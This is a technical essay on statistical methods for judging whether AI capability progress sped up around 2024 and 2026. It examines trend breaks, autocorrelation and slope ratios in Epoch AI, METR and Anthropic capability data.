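|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth, index | 140 | 141 | 142 | 143 | 144 | 145 |
| Steady growth, minutes | 60 | 69 | 79 | 91 | 104 | 120 |
| Slope change, index | 140 | 141 | 142 | 144 | 146 | 148 |
| Slope change, compressed index | 140 | 141 | 142 | 143 | 144 | 145 |
| Jump, index | 140 | 141 | 142 | 152 | 153 | 154 |
| Jump, minutes | 60 | 69 | 79 | 317 | 364 | 418 |
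| Jump, compressed index | 140 | 141 | 142 | 147 | 147.5 | 148 |

Steady growth becomes accelerating growth when the unit is minutes, and the slope change disappears on the compressed index. The jump stands out in every unit. On the index, the slope is the same before and after the jump, but in minutes it is about five times steeper afterwards. Rescaling can therefore turn a pure level shift into a level shift with a slope change.

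A rescaling could hide the jump only by shrinking the whole gap between 142 and 152. That would be hard to defend if weaker models had scores spread across the gap and clearly differed in what they could do.

In theory, a sharp slope change is more robust to rescaling than the table suggests. A smooth rescaling multiplies the slopes just before and just after the break by the same number, so their ratio stays the same. The compressed index removes the break only because it has its own kink at 142. But analysts can't measure the slope at a single moment from a few dozen noisy points, so they compare average slopes over a year or more on each side. A smooth change of unit can alter those averages considerably.

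Equal steps on METR's logarithmic time scale may not be equal increases in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost linearly elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's 3.5 minutes and o1-preview's 22 are 2.7 doublings apart on METR's scale but close together in difficulty. If log horizon rose steadily, a plot of difficulty would show two climbs separated by a plateau.

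Critics conclude that no capability scale is more correct than the others, so a finding that progress accelerated depends partly on the scale used. Epoch AI replies that the ECI is linear, so a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, and relative changes in slope indicate faster or slower progress. But the equal spacing comes from the S-shaped curve that the ECI assumes between capability and benchmark scores. On that curve, a rise from 50% to 73% counts as much as a rise from 73% to 88%. If scores rose in a straight line between 0% and 100%, the first rise would count about one and a half times as much as the second. Ho and colleagues tried such a line and found that it predicted held-out scores about as well, so the fit gives little reason to prefer one spacing over the other.

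They also found that ability on their scale predicts the logarithm of METR's horizons with an R² of 0.85. This agreement is some evidence that neither scale is arbitrary, but it is weaker evidence about a bend. Both methods use the same S-shaped curve and rely heavily on coding and reasoning tests at the difficult end, so the same distortion could bend both series at about the same time.

A forecaster's question often determines the unit. Someone who wants to know when models will reach a one-month horizon needs a series of horizons. The scale on which the forecaster draws a straight line affects the predicted crossing date, though not the true one. Past data can help the forecaster choose a scale by showing on which one straight lines have best predicted later models.

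### A checklist for the data

In its comparison of growth curves, Epoch AI prepared each dataset in four ways, and its main conclusions held in all of them.

| Version | Contents | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Records on release | Each model that beat all earlier ones | Favors lucky measurements |
| Named releases | Main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Leaves out other companies and minor variants |
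| Daily maximum | The best score available on each day | More frequent releases look like faster progress |
| Daily interpolated | Straight lines between successive records | Uses later records to fill in earlier days |

The daily maximum can lag well behind the trend because it stays flat between records while the trend keeps rising. If the trend rises 14 points a year, the maximum lags it by 3.5 points on average when records come every six months, and by 1.2 points when they come every two months. More frequent releases alone could therefore raise the maximum by 2.3 points relative to the trend.

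Daily versions also add rows without adding information. Suppose 17 records span 1,000 days, and a break improves the BIC's misfit term by 9.1 on the records. With the same proportional reduction in variance, the break would improve that term by about 535 on the daily rows, while the penalty for two parameters would rise only from 5.7 to 13.8. Daily data can help compare forecasts, but the days should not be treated as independent observations in an ordinary BIC.

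Before running a test, an analyst should:

1. Save the data with their version and download date, and keep old copies to see how refitting changes past scores.
2. Avoid joining two versions of a test suite unless enough models took both to estimate the offset.
3. List missing models, and use release dates rather than the dates on which somebody published a measurement.
4. Choose the main unit before looking for breaks, then repeat the analysis in at least one other.
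5. Build all four versions of the dataset, and examine the full set of models as well as the records.
6. Record each score's error, give uncertain scores less weight, and repeat the test without models near the limit of the suite.
7. Let deviations fade by calendar time in one analysis and by release in another.
8. Simulate steady progress through the whole process, from noisy test scores to the running maximum, and count the false breaks. Ho and colleagues simulated benchmark scores without any acceleration, and their detection method still reported one in 38% of cases on average. Their simulated noise was independent, so persistent deviations could make false alarms more common.

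## Did AI progress change pace in 2024?

Epoch AI concluded that AI progress changed pace in 2024. Its analysis covered 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which 17 set a record on the ECI. It fitted two joined lines to those records, tried 5,000 break dates away from the ends of the series, and kept the date that gave the smallest sum of squared errors.

| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% interval |
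|---|---|---|
| Growth before the break | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Growth after the break | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Speed-up | 1.85 times | 1.3 to 3.1 times |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

The two joined lines have a BIC of 47.0, against 50.4 for a single line, and a lower BIC is better. The Akaike criterion, which penalizes parameters less, gives odds of 13.5 to 1 in favor of the break. But statisticians usually correct it for short series, because each extra parameter fits more noise when there are few points. With the correction, the odds fall to about 2 to 1.

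### The same 17 points with persistent errors

Epoch AI published its scores, so anyone can repeat the fit and include the autocorrelation that Epoch AI left out. Epoch AI did not do the calculations below, but they use its scores.

| Record | Released | ECI | Gap to single line | Gap to joined lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | Dec 2021 | 104.0 | −3.9 | −5.9 |
| GLaM | Dec 2021 | 109.0 | +0.9 | −1.1 |
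| Megatron-Turing NLG | Jan 2022 | 110.0 | +0.5 | −1.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | Mar 2022 | 118.6 | +7.8 | +6.4 |
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 125.8 | +4.1 | +5.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Feb 2024 | 126.6 | −5.6 | −1.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Apr 2024 | 127.3 | −6.1 | −2.2 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.3 | −6.0 | −2.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 132.3 | −2.4 | +1.0 |
| o1-mini | Sep 2024 | 136.4 | −1.6 | +0.4 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 142.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
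| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Apr 2025 | 144.0 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 146.8 | +2.3 | +1.6 |
| o3-pro | Jun 2025 | 148.8 | +2.7 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 150.0 | +2.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | Oct 2025 | 150.3 | +0.7 | −2.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 154.0 | +3.1 | −0.3 |

The single line rises 10.9 points a year. Its squared gaps from the data add up to 236.8, compared with 138.2 for the joined lines. Using these sums in the BIC formula reproduces Epoch AI's values of 50.4 and 47.0, which confirms that these are the same 17 data points.

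The estimate of φ is the sum of the products of each gap and the next, divided by the sum of the squared gaps. For the single line, φ is 111.8/236.8, or 0.47, so the 17 points count as about six independent ones by the shortcut n(1 − φ)/(1 + φ). For the joined lines, φ is 32.1/138.2, or 0.23.

The next step replaces each gap e(i) with the part that the previous gap does not predict:

S = (1 − φ²)·e(1)² + Σ (e(i) − φ·e(i−1))², summed over i from 2 to n.

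The score for a model with AR(1) errors is then

BIC = n·log(S/n) − log(1 − φ²) + p·log n,

where p includes one extra parameter for φ.

| Model | Squared error (S for AR(1)) | φ | Parameters | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single line, independent errors | 236.8 | none | 2 | 50.4 |
| Single line, AR(1) errors | 178.5 | 0.47 | 3 | 48.7 |
| Joined lines, independent errors | 138.2 | none | 4 | 47.0 |
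| Joined lines, AR(1) errors | 128.8 | 0.23 | 5 | 48.7 |

When both models have AR(1) errors, the break loses its lead and the two are tied. However, the joined lines score better without AR(1) errors. Comparing the best version of each model, 47.0 against 48.7, gives odds of about 2.4 to 1 in favor of the break. Giving all four models equal weight beforehand produces a similar result, a 71% probability of a break, compared with 85% from Epoch AI's two models.

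The calculation makes two approximations. It takes φ from the ordinary least-squares gaps instead of estimating everything together. This matters little, because a joint fit at the same break date changes each score by less than 0.1. The calculation also treats the records as equally spaced, although the time between them ranges from five days to a year. Letting correlation fade with calendar time would require a separate term for measurement error, because Gopher and GLaM came out five days apart and differ by five points. That term would add another parameter to estimate from 17 data points.

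With 17 points, the estimate of φ has a standard error of about 0.24, so the single line's true φ could be close to zero or close to one.

Seventeen points are far too few to estimate the memory parameter d. An analyst could instead pick d to match the lag-one autocorrelation of 0.47, which gives about 0.32. But an AR(1) model with φ = 0.47 matches it too, and the analyst would have to choose between the two without support from the data. The 17 points are equivalent to about six independent points under the AR(1) model, but only about three with d = 0.32.

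Epoch AI checked its result by drawing 2,000 random sets of 17 records from the original 17, with repeats allowed. The joined lines had the better BIC in about 80% of the sets. This shows that the bend does not depend on one or two records, but it is little evidence about persistence, because the method treats every record as independent. Four records in a row, from February to May 2024, lie below the single line. If they share a cause, they are closer to one low observation than four, but resampling draws them separately. A typical resample also contains only about 11 different records, while the BIC is still calculated as if there were 17.

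A significance test on the change in slope gives weaker support for the break. The slope rises by 7.1 points a year with a standard error of 2.3, so T is 3.2. Allowing for autocorrelation (φ = 0.23) widens the standard error by about a quarter and lowers T to 2.5. In the study of recent warming, Beaulieu and colleagues needed a T above 3.1 because they had searched for the break date, and the threshold for a series of 17 points should probably be at least as high.

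*TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts at choosing experiments, handles the search for a break date more carefully than a BIC comparison alone. It fits separate lines before and after every possible date, takes the largest F-statistic, and computes its p-value by bootstrap. For one of its two measures, the largest F was 7.2, which would normally be significant for a date fixed in advance, but the bootstrap p-value was 0.12, so *TasteVal* kept the single line. The same approach would suit the ECI, provided the simulated series had persistent errors.

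### A slow year between two fast stretches

Epoch AI's model requires its two lines to meet, but the 17 data points fit much better without that requirement. The best simple alternative is a level shift, with a constant slope of 15.7 points a year and a drop of 15.9 points somewhere between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. A running maximum can't fall, so the drop represents a pause in which the frontier lost about a year of growth. Both models have four parameters, but the level shift has a BIC of 39.4, which is 7.5 better than Epoch AI's model and corresponds to odds of about 40 to 1 in favor of the level shift.

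On this reading, AI progress stalled for a year after GPT-4 and then returned to its earlier pace, rather than doubling its pace in 2024.

The level shift deserves only limited trust, for two reasons. It was chosen after looking at the data, which makes a model's fit look better than it is. It also depends on four scores from before 2023, which are the least precise in the table. Gopher's interval runs from 82 to 110 and Megatron-Turing's from 94 to 127, while Gemini 3 Pro's runs from 152 to 158. Epoch AI had to relax its usual rules on how many benchmark results a model needs in order to include models this old, and it urges caution with scores from before 2023.

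Leaving those four scores out makes the case for a change in slope far stronger. When two lines joined at April 2024 are fitted to the 13 records from GPT-4 onward, the slope is 2.7 points a year before that date and 16.2 after it. The BIC is 20.9 for the joined lines and 35.4 for a single line, and allowing for AR(1) errors closes only about 2 points of that 14.5-point gap.

Both versions of the series show that the frontier barely moved in the year after GPT-4 and has risen at about 16 points a year since spring 2024. They differ on what came before GPT-4, and therefore on whether the slow year or the fast years were the exception. The evidence that the pace varied is strong, but the evidence for a slope change in 2024, meaning a permanent move to a faster pace, is much weaker because it depends on treating the slow year as normal.

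Persistent growth rates would also produce a fast stretch, a slow one and another fast one, but three stretches are too few to show that persistence is the cause.

Epoch AI has since changed how it calculates the index, and *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry) describes the new method. Repeating the analysis on current scores would therefore start from somewhat different numbers.

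### Predicting the models that came next

In April 2026, Epoch AI instead tested its eight curves on their predictions. It fitted them to the early part of each dataset, predicted the results of later models, then added one more observation to the fit and repeated the process. Its main measure was the average error for predictions up to six months ahead. This test doesn't require a penalty for parameters, because a curve that fits noise predicts poorly.

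It ran the test on four measures of capability: the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon on a log scale, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning programming. On the first three, two separate lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a jump in capability and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On the WeirdML V2 index, a single straight line predicted best.

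This is better evidence of a change than the BIC comparison, because a single line fitted to the earlier data predicted later models poorly. It does not show which kind of change occurred. Epoch AI dropped single observations, or blocks of the daily data, to see whether the ranking would flip. Several curves that accelerate without any break also did well, and Epoch AI says it can't estimate the growth rate precisely.

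The test's windows overlap, so they also provide less independent evidence than separate windows would. For the ECI, the first predictions use data up to June 2024, and the report appeared 22 months later, which leaves room for at most three six-month periods without overlap. One long run of high scores would make a single line fail in most of the windows.

The winning model also relies on hindsight, because Epoch AI separated reasoning models from the rest after they were known to be better. In June 2024, nobody could have fitted a trend line to reasoning models, since none had been released.

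None of the eight curves allows for persistent errors, so none accounts for how far the latest record is above or below the fitted line. A forecast from a line with AR(1) or long-memory errors would start from the latest record and drift back toward the trend. If the initial gap is large, this could make a considerable difference over six months. A random walk with drift would have been an even simpler alternative to test. Without these models, the result shows only that two lines beat one line with independent errors, which is easier than beating a model with persistent errors.

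The WeirdML result could mean the speed-up was narrow. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. The three measures that did speed up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it might well miss a real break.

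### What METR's horizons add

METR's series goes back to 2019, so it can help show what came before GPT-4. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and noted that the trend may have sped up in 2024.

Epoch AI's first analysis also fitted joined lines to these horizons and found a 40% acceleration in October 2024, half a year later than in the ECI. Forecasters who fitted joined lines to METR's list on their own have tended to get March or April 2024. One of them repeatedly refitted the lines after removing a random fifth of the points. Half of the resulting dates fell between late February and early May 2024, but one in twenty fell at the start of 2023 or earlier. The bend may be real, but its date is a poor guide to its cause because small changes in the data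 can move it by months.

The doubling times between a few landmark models, taken from the horizons in Epoch AI's data, show the same slow stretch as the ECI:

| Stretch | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 (Nov 2019) to GPT-4 (Mar 2023) | 173 days |
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 258 days |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (19 Nov 2025) | 166 days |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 (24 Nov 2025) | 132 days |

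The last two rows end five days apart. Horizons were growing at their pace from before GPT-4 if the data stop at the first endpoint, but about 30% faster if they stop at the second, and the interval for Opus 4.5's horizon runs from 1.8 to 20 hours. So at the end of 2025, these horizons did not show whether the old pace had returned or a new one had begun. Horizons on METR's newer task suite have doubled every 89 days since 2024, which suggests a new pace, although the new tasks account for part of that speed.

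ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Those figures suggest that most of the speed-up came after 2024, which fits a gradual acceleration, or a late break, better than a bend in April 2024.

Measuring progress by task length doesn't explain the pattern. Fithian found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are about equally hard for AI, and the best models had horizons in that range from GPT-4 until late 2024. Horizons should therefore have grown unusually fast during that period and slowed afterwards, but they grew slowly and then sped up. If progress were measured by task difficulty instead, the slow period after GPT-4 would look even slower.

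One reader of *METR Time Horizons* saw stagnation in METR's 80% horizons, then a jump they attributed to reinforcement learning, and then a return to the earlier slope. This is close to the level-shift reading of the ECI, including the recovery.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) used the same data to make a very different forecast, that capabilities would level off. It fitted one S-shaped curve to base models and another to reasoning ability. Growth in the first began to slow just after o1-preview appeared, and the paper forecast that growth in the second would soon slow too. The paper evaluated its curves by their fit to past data, and they had more parameters than METR's exponential. The record ECI score has kept rising through November 2026, with no leveling off.

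### Did reasoning models cause it?

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. Epoch AI's best estimate of the break date is 157 days earlier, and the estimate's 90% interval ends in August. If the estimate is right, something other than these models started the acceleration.

The date is not that firm. Moving the break to 12 September worsens the fit by only 2.4 BIC points, which gives odds of about 3 to 1 against September, even assuming independent errors. One of the records that pulls the break forward also seems to be misdated. The first analysis gives Gemini 1.5 Pro a score of 132.3 in May 2024, but Epoch AI's September 2026 data list two versions of the model, scoring 127.2 in May and 132.7 in September. The older table apparently paired the later version's score with the earlier version's date. Replacing that record with Claude 3.5 Sonnet,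 which would then have set the record in June, moves the best-fitting break date to early May.

Comparing models released at about the same time gives better evidence than break dates, because it removes the effect of time. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 from the same base model as V3, an ordinary chatbot, and released it 25 days after V3. R1 scored 139.7 and V3 scored 133.1, a gap of 6.6 points, which equals almost half a year of progress at the later pace. This is strong evidence that reasoning training raised the level of capability, but it doesn't show whether progress also became faster, because a one-time gain raises the level without changing the rate of progress.

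The case that reasoning also raised the slope rests on Epoch AI's newest pair of trend lines, which rise 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models. But the slower line starts with GPT-4, so it includes the slow year that followed. Without GPT-4, the nine other record-setting non-reasoning models, from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to GPT-4.5 a year later, improved by 10.8 points a year. Non-reasoning models therefore also improved faster in 2024, and several of them came out before any reasoning model existed. Compared with these nine, reasoning models improve about 1.3 times as fast, rather than 2.3 times.

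Reinforcement learning could still be the common cause, since companies can use it to train models that don't write out their reasoning. The two groups also overlap for less than six months. Epoch AI treats every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so after February 2025 its data can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of time.

Better pretraining is another possible explanation. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a large body of text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines loss figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its base models since GPT-3.5. When two joined lines are fitted to the data, they meet in February 2026. The loss fell 0.022 a year from 2022 until then, and 0.156 a year afterward. If OpenAI's base models did not improve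 any faster in 2024, the company's gains that year probably came from what it did after pretraining. However, the figures cover only one company and one test set, made from OpenAI's own code. A fit with a single bend would also place it at the largest change, and could miss a smaller one in 2024.

The 2024 break may not have been industry-wide either. In a November 2026 post to the long-running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) pointed out that the frontier's acceleration came from OpenAI, whose models overtook the others and then made up most of the record. Anthropic's models show no such speed-up in 2024. Their break came in late 2025 and was about as large.

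Epoch AI's September data broadly agree. OpenAI's best score rose by only 2.6 points in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, then by 33 points in the next two years. Anthropic's best score rose 12.9 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, and 22.4 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But the second rate falls to 16.4 points a year if the period ends with Claude Opus 4.8, twelve days before Fable 5.

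If each company speeds up once, when it adopts large-scale reinforcement learning, the frontier's break date only reflects when the leading company did so. That would explain why the date is so unstable. It would also make the frontier series unreliable for detecting breaks, because a change of leader can change its slope even when no company has changed pace. Fitting each company's records separately would avoid this problem, but the series would be even shorter.

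The later break has competing explanations. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR studied Anthropic in November 2026 and found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of this acceleration to AI systems doing AI research, but nostalgebraist suspects that it is the reasoning speed-up of 2024, delayed by a year at Anthropic.

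Under the two explanations, a company's progress should settle onto a new straight line if it adopts a new training method once, but keep accelerating if AI is speeding up its own development. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, which is above the earlier trend for reasoning models and compatible with either explanation.

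## Judging one model that lands above the trend

Forecasters often have to interpret a surprising model before they have seen its successors. Claude Mythos Preview is a useful case because several models have followed it. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, and reported that its models' capabilities had recently grown 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before.

### How two points produced a fourfold speed-up

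Those ratios come from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the company combined Epoch AI's public data with results from hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and placed about 300 models on one scale. Few models and benchmarks link the two sets of results, so AECI scores are not comparable with public ECI scores.

Anthropic looks for acceleration by keeping only the models that set a company record, picking one as the break and fitting a line to each side. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one. With the break at Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28.

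Both ratios describe the same jump. Suppose all earlier models lie on an old line with slope b, Mythos Preview lies G points above it, and the two fitted lines meet at the previous model, released Δt years earlier. Then

slope ratio = 1 + G/(b·Δt).

As the later segment gets shorter, Δt shrinks but the gap G stays the same, so the ratio grows without limit. Anthropic later put G at 5.8 points and b at 13.6 points a year. If the lines meet at Opus 4.6, which came out 61 days before Mythos Preview, the ratio is 3.6. If they meet at Opus 4.5, the later segment covers 134 days and includes Opus 4.6, which lies on the old line and pulls the slope down, so the ratio is 1.9. These values are close to Anthropic's 4.28 and 1.86, which came from a fit with a slightly steeper old line.

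The ratio also depends on which date counts as the release. Anthropic's staff began using an early version on 24 February, and the company never released the model to the general public. The table uses the same score with different dates.

| Date given to Mythos Preview | Days after Opus 4.6 | Points above the old line | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First internal use, 24 February | 19 | 7.4 | 11.4 |
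| Announcement, 7 April | 61 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Imagined public release, 7 May | 91 | 4.7 | 2.4 |

The early version probably scored lower than the final one, so 11.4 is too high. Still, moving the date by a month changes the ratio more than most real accelerations would.

A slope ratio also shows a speed-up when only the level has shifted. Suppose Anthropic released six more models over the following year, each exactly 5.8 points above the old line. Growth would have returned to 13.6 points a year immediately after the jump, but fitting two lines that meet at Opus 4.6 would still give a ratio of about 1.5. The fit has no term for a jump, so the jump appears as a steeper slope.

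Measurement error also affects the ratio. If Mythos Preview's score were two points too high, the two-point slope would be 12 points a year too steep and the ratio 0.9 too high. Anthropic acknowledges that the error bars are large because few of its benchmarks are hard enough to measure a model this capable. The range from 1.86 to 4.3 shows only how much the ratio depends on the choice of break and does not include this error.

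A prediction interval for the next model is a better first check than a slope ratio, because it needs no break date. Anthropic's old trend line is fitted to eight models. If they were evenly spaced, a ninth model 5.8 points above the line would fall outside the 95% interval only if the typical scatter around the line were less than about 1.9 points. Scatter that small is plausible, because Anthropic describes the old trend as steady, but a result outside the interval would not be overwhelming evidence of a departure from the trend.

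### The model that came nine days later

Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April. The model's system card put it 1.0 point above the trend line through Opus 4.6, which is within the error bars, and put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the same line. At 13.6 points a year, those gaps equal about one month and five months of progress.

The two models came out nine days apart, so a change in the rate of progress can't explain the 4.8 points between them. The most likely reason is that Mythos Preview is larger. Mowshowitz attributed its lead to size in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, and Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it costs about five times as much to use, which suggests it is about five times as large. A company that adds a larger class of model gets a level shift in its record scores even if each class keeps improving at the old pace.

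Opus 4.7 had no effect on the slope ratio, because Anthropic's method counts only models that set a new record, and Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview. The method therefore excluded the first new evidence against a fourfold speed-up. Including Opus 4.7 in the fit with the break at Opus 4.6 would have lowered the ratio from 3.6 to 2.3.

Opus 4.7 did not settle the matter, however, because it came too soon to have benefited much from Mythos Preview's help with research, and because a smaller model is weak evidence of how quickly larger ones will improve.

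### What the next models should look like

The possible explanations imply different results for later models. The table shows how far above the old line each model should land under each explanation, assuming one comparable model every two months.

| Explanation | Next model, June 2026 | Sixth model, April 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier with an independent error | 0 | 0 |
| Level shift | 5.8 | 5.8 |
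| Slope change, 1.86 times since Opus 4.5 | 6.2 | 16.0 |
| Persistent deviation, AR(1) with φ = 0.5 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| Persistent deviation, long memory with d = 0.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |

The next model's score can help show whether the high result was an outlier or part of a lasting change. It cannot help distinguish a level shift from a slope change, because the two predictions for that model differ by only 0.4 points. The gap does not reach four points until late September 2026.

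A chart that shows only record-setting models would be slow to reveal an outlier. The old trend line would not reach Mythos Preview's score until about 10 September, so most models released before then would set no record and not appear on the chart.

The first results after Opus 4.7 favored an outlier or a fading deviation. Anthropic (2026) concluded in its 28 May system card for Claude Opus 4.8 that the model did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. The old line had risen 1.9 points by then, so if that conclusion also holds on the AECI, Opus 4.8 was at most 3.9 points above the line. But Opus 4.8, like Opus 4.7, was from the smaller class of models.

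In June, Anthropic released the first proper successor, a single model in two configurations: Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners. Fable 5 scored higher on Epoch AI's public index than any earlier Anthropic model.

In November, METR published a chart of AECI scores that included several unreleased models. Mowshowitz observed that a single jump at Mythos Preview, with no change in pace, could explain the public models' scores alone, but that the unreleased models' scores ruled this out. Adding recent models raised the estimated slope ratio from about 1.7, in the system card for a Haiku model, to about 1.9.

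The data may contain both a jump and a slope change. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw METR's chart with different trend lines. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the points quite well. Delaying the slope change until ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview gave a ratio of 1.69. These fits were judged by eye, with no penalty for the extra parameters, so they show only that a smaller slope change is possible.

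When dprkay fitted the two classes separately, the Mythos models rose 27 to 29 points a year and the Opus models 34.8. The two rates can't both last, because the smaller Opus models would soon overtake the larger Mythos models. The Opus models may be catching up temporarily, perhaps because Anthropic trains them on Mythos outputs. Opus 5.5 was already close to the Mythos line. If the Mythos models' lead were a deviation that fades, they should instead have dropped back toward the old Opus line.

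### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's chart came from an eleven-week investigation at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, so the confidence interval leaves out some of the uncertainty.

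At 1.9 times the old pace, a year of progress should put the newest model about 12 points above a line that rises 13.6 points a year. A lasting jump of 5.8 points would account for almost half of that. A jump alone could also produce a high slope ratio. Suppose a model came out every two months from December 2025 to October 2026, with the models up to February on the old line and the later ones 5.8 points above it. Fitting two lines that meet in October 2025 would then give a ratio of 1.5, the bottom of METR's interval. METR's data are therefore better evidence that Anthropic's progress rose above its old line than that its pace has permanently doubled.

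Whether the faster pace will last depends partly on its cause. In April, after interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the gains behind Mythos Preview to human research. Its technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double overall progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It also pointed out that a model's score reflects the research that went into building it, not the research the model will later speed up.

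Todd had thought the two most likely explanations for Mythos Preview's result were a fluke and an unusually large increase in training compute, which a company can't repeat at will. But Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but said other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. dprkay suggested that METR might have ruled out compute only as the cause of the steeper slope, in which case a larger model could still have caused a jump.

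Outsiders can't check most of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

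### One company, the whole frontier and one skill

Mythos Preview looks much less surprising when compared with other companies' models. Todd cites an outside estimate that converts its AECI score to about 161 on the public ECI, which put it on the industry's trend. Epoch AI's September line, extended back to 7 April, gives 159.6, only 1.4 points below that estimate. The true score may be slightly lower than estimated, because Anthropic set its scale using a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet than Epoch AI did.

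This is compatible with a jump of 5.8 points on Anthropic's own index, because Anthropic had been behind the frontier. A company that catches up rises above its own trend without moving the industry above its trend. The two indexes may also weigh skills differently. Todd's best guess is that the AECI contains more coding and other work that AI agents do alone, while mathematics counts for more at the top of the public index. The converted score is not independent support, because it starts from the same AECI data.

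METR's ratio also fell, from 1.9 to 1.4, when METR included models from all developers. METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, Anthropic's acceleration would look larger than it was. nostalgebraist notes that Anthropic's break in late 2025 also appears in the public ECI, so the AECI's private benchmarks can't fully explain it.

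A forecast about one risk may need a narrower index. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, which mostly measure how well models exploit known weaknesses in software. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was three months ahead (1 to 5 months). So both models were probably above trend on this skill, with Mythos Preview further ahead.

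Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 depended on the version and the tests. An early checkpoint scored very close to GPT-5.5, and several of the benchmarks people first used to compare the models were nearly saturated. The lead was larger when testers used the April version and harder tests.

Mythos Preview's successor shows little sign of a steeper cyber trend. Two months later, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as "only modestly above" Mythos Preview on cyber evaluations. On CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can carry out complete attacks in a simulated setting, Opus 4.8 succeeded in 16.6% of runs, Mythos Preview in 29.2% and Mythos 5 in 36.7%. On an S-shaped curve like the ECI's, the step from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 is a little under half the step from Opus 4.8 to Mythos Preview. These results fit a level shift better than a lasting slope change as steep as the one in April, although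 one benchmark and one successor are weak evidence.

### Watching for a change as models arrive

If an analyst tests the trend after every release, the chance of a false alarm grows with each test. Six independent tests a year at the 5% level have a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm in the first year and a 60% chance within three years. A stricter threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays the detection of real changes. Analysts should therefore report a monitoring rule's average time to a false alarm and its average delay in detecting a real change.

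A detection delay can be misleading when reported without the false-alarm rate. Ho and colleagues detected a simulated doubling in the pace of progress within about three months, partly because they accepted a false-alarm rate of 38%.

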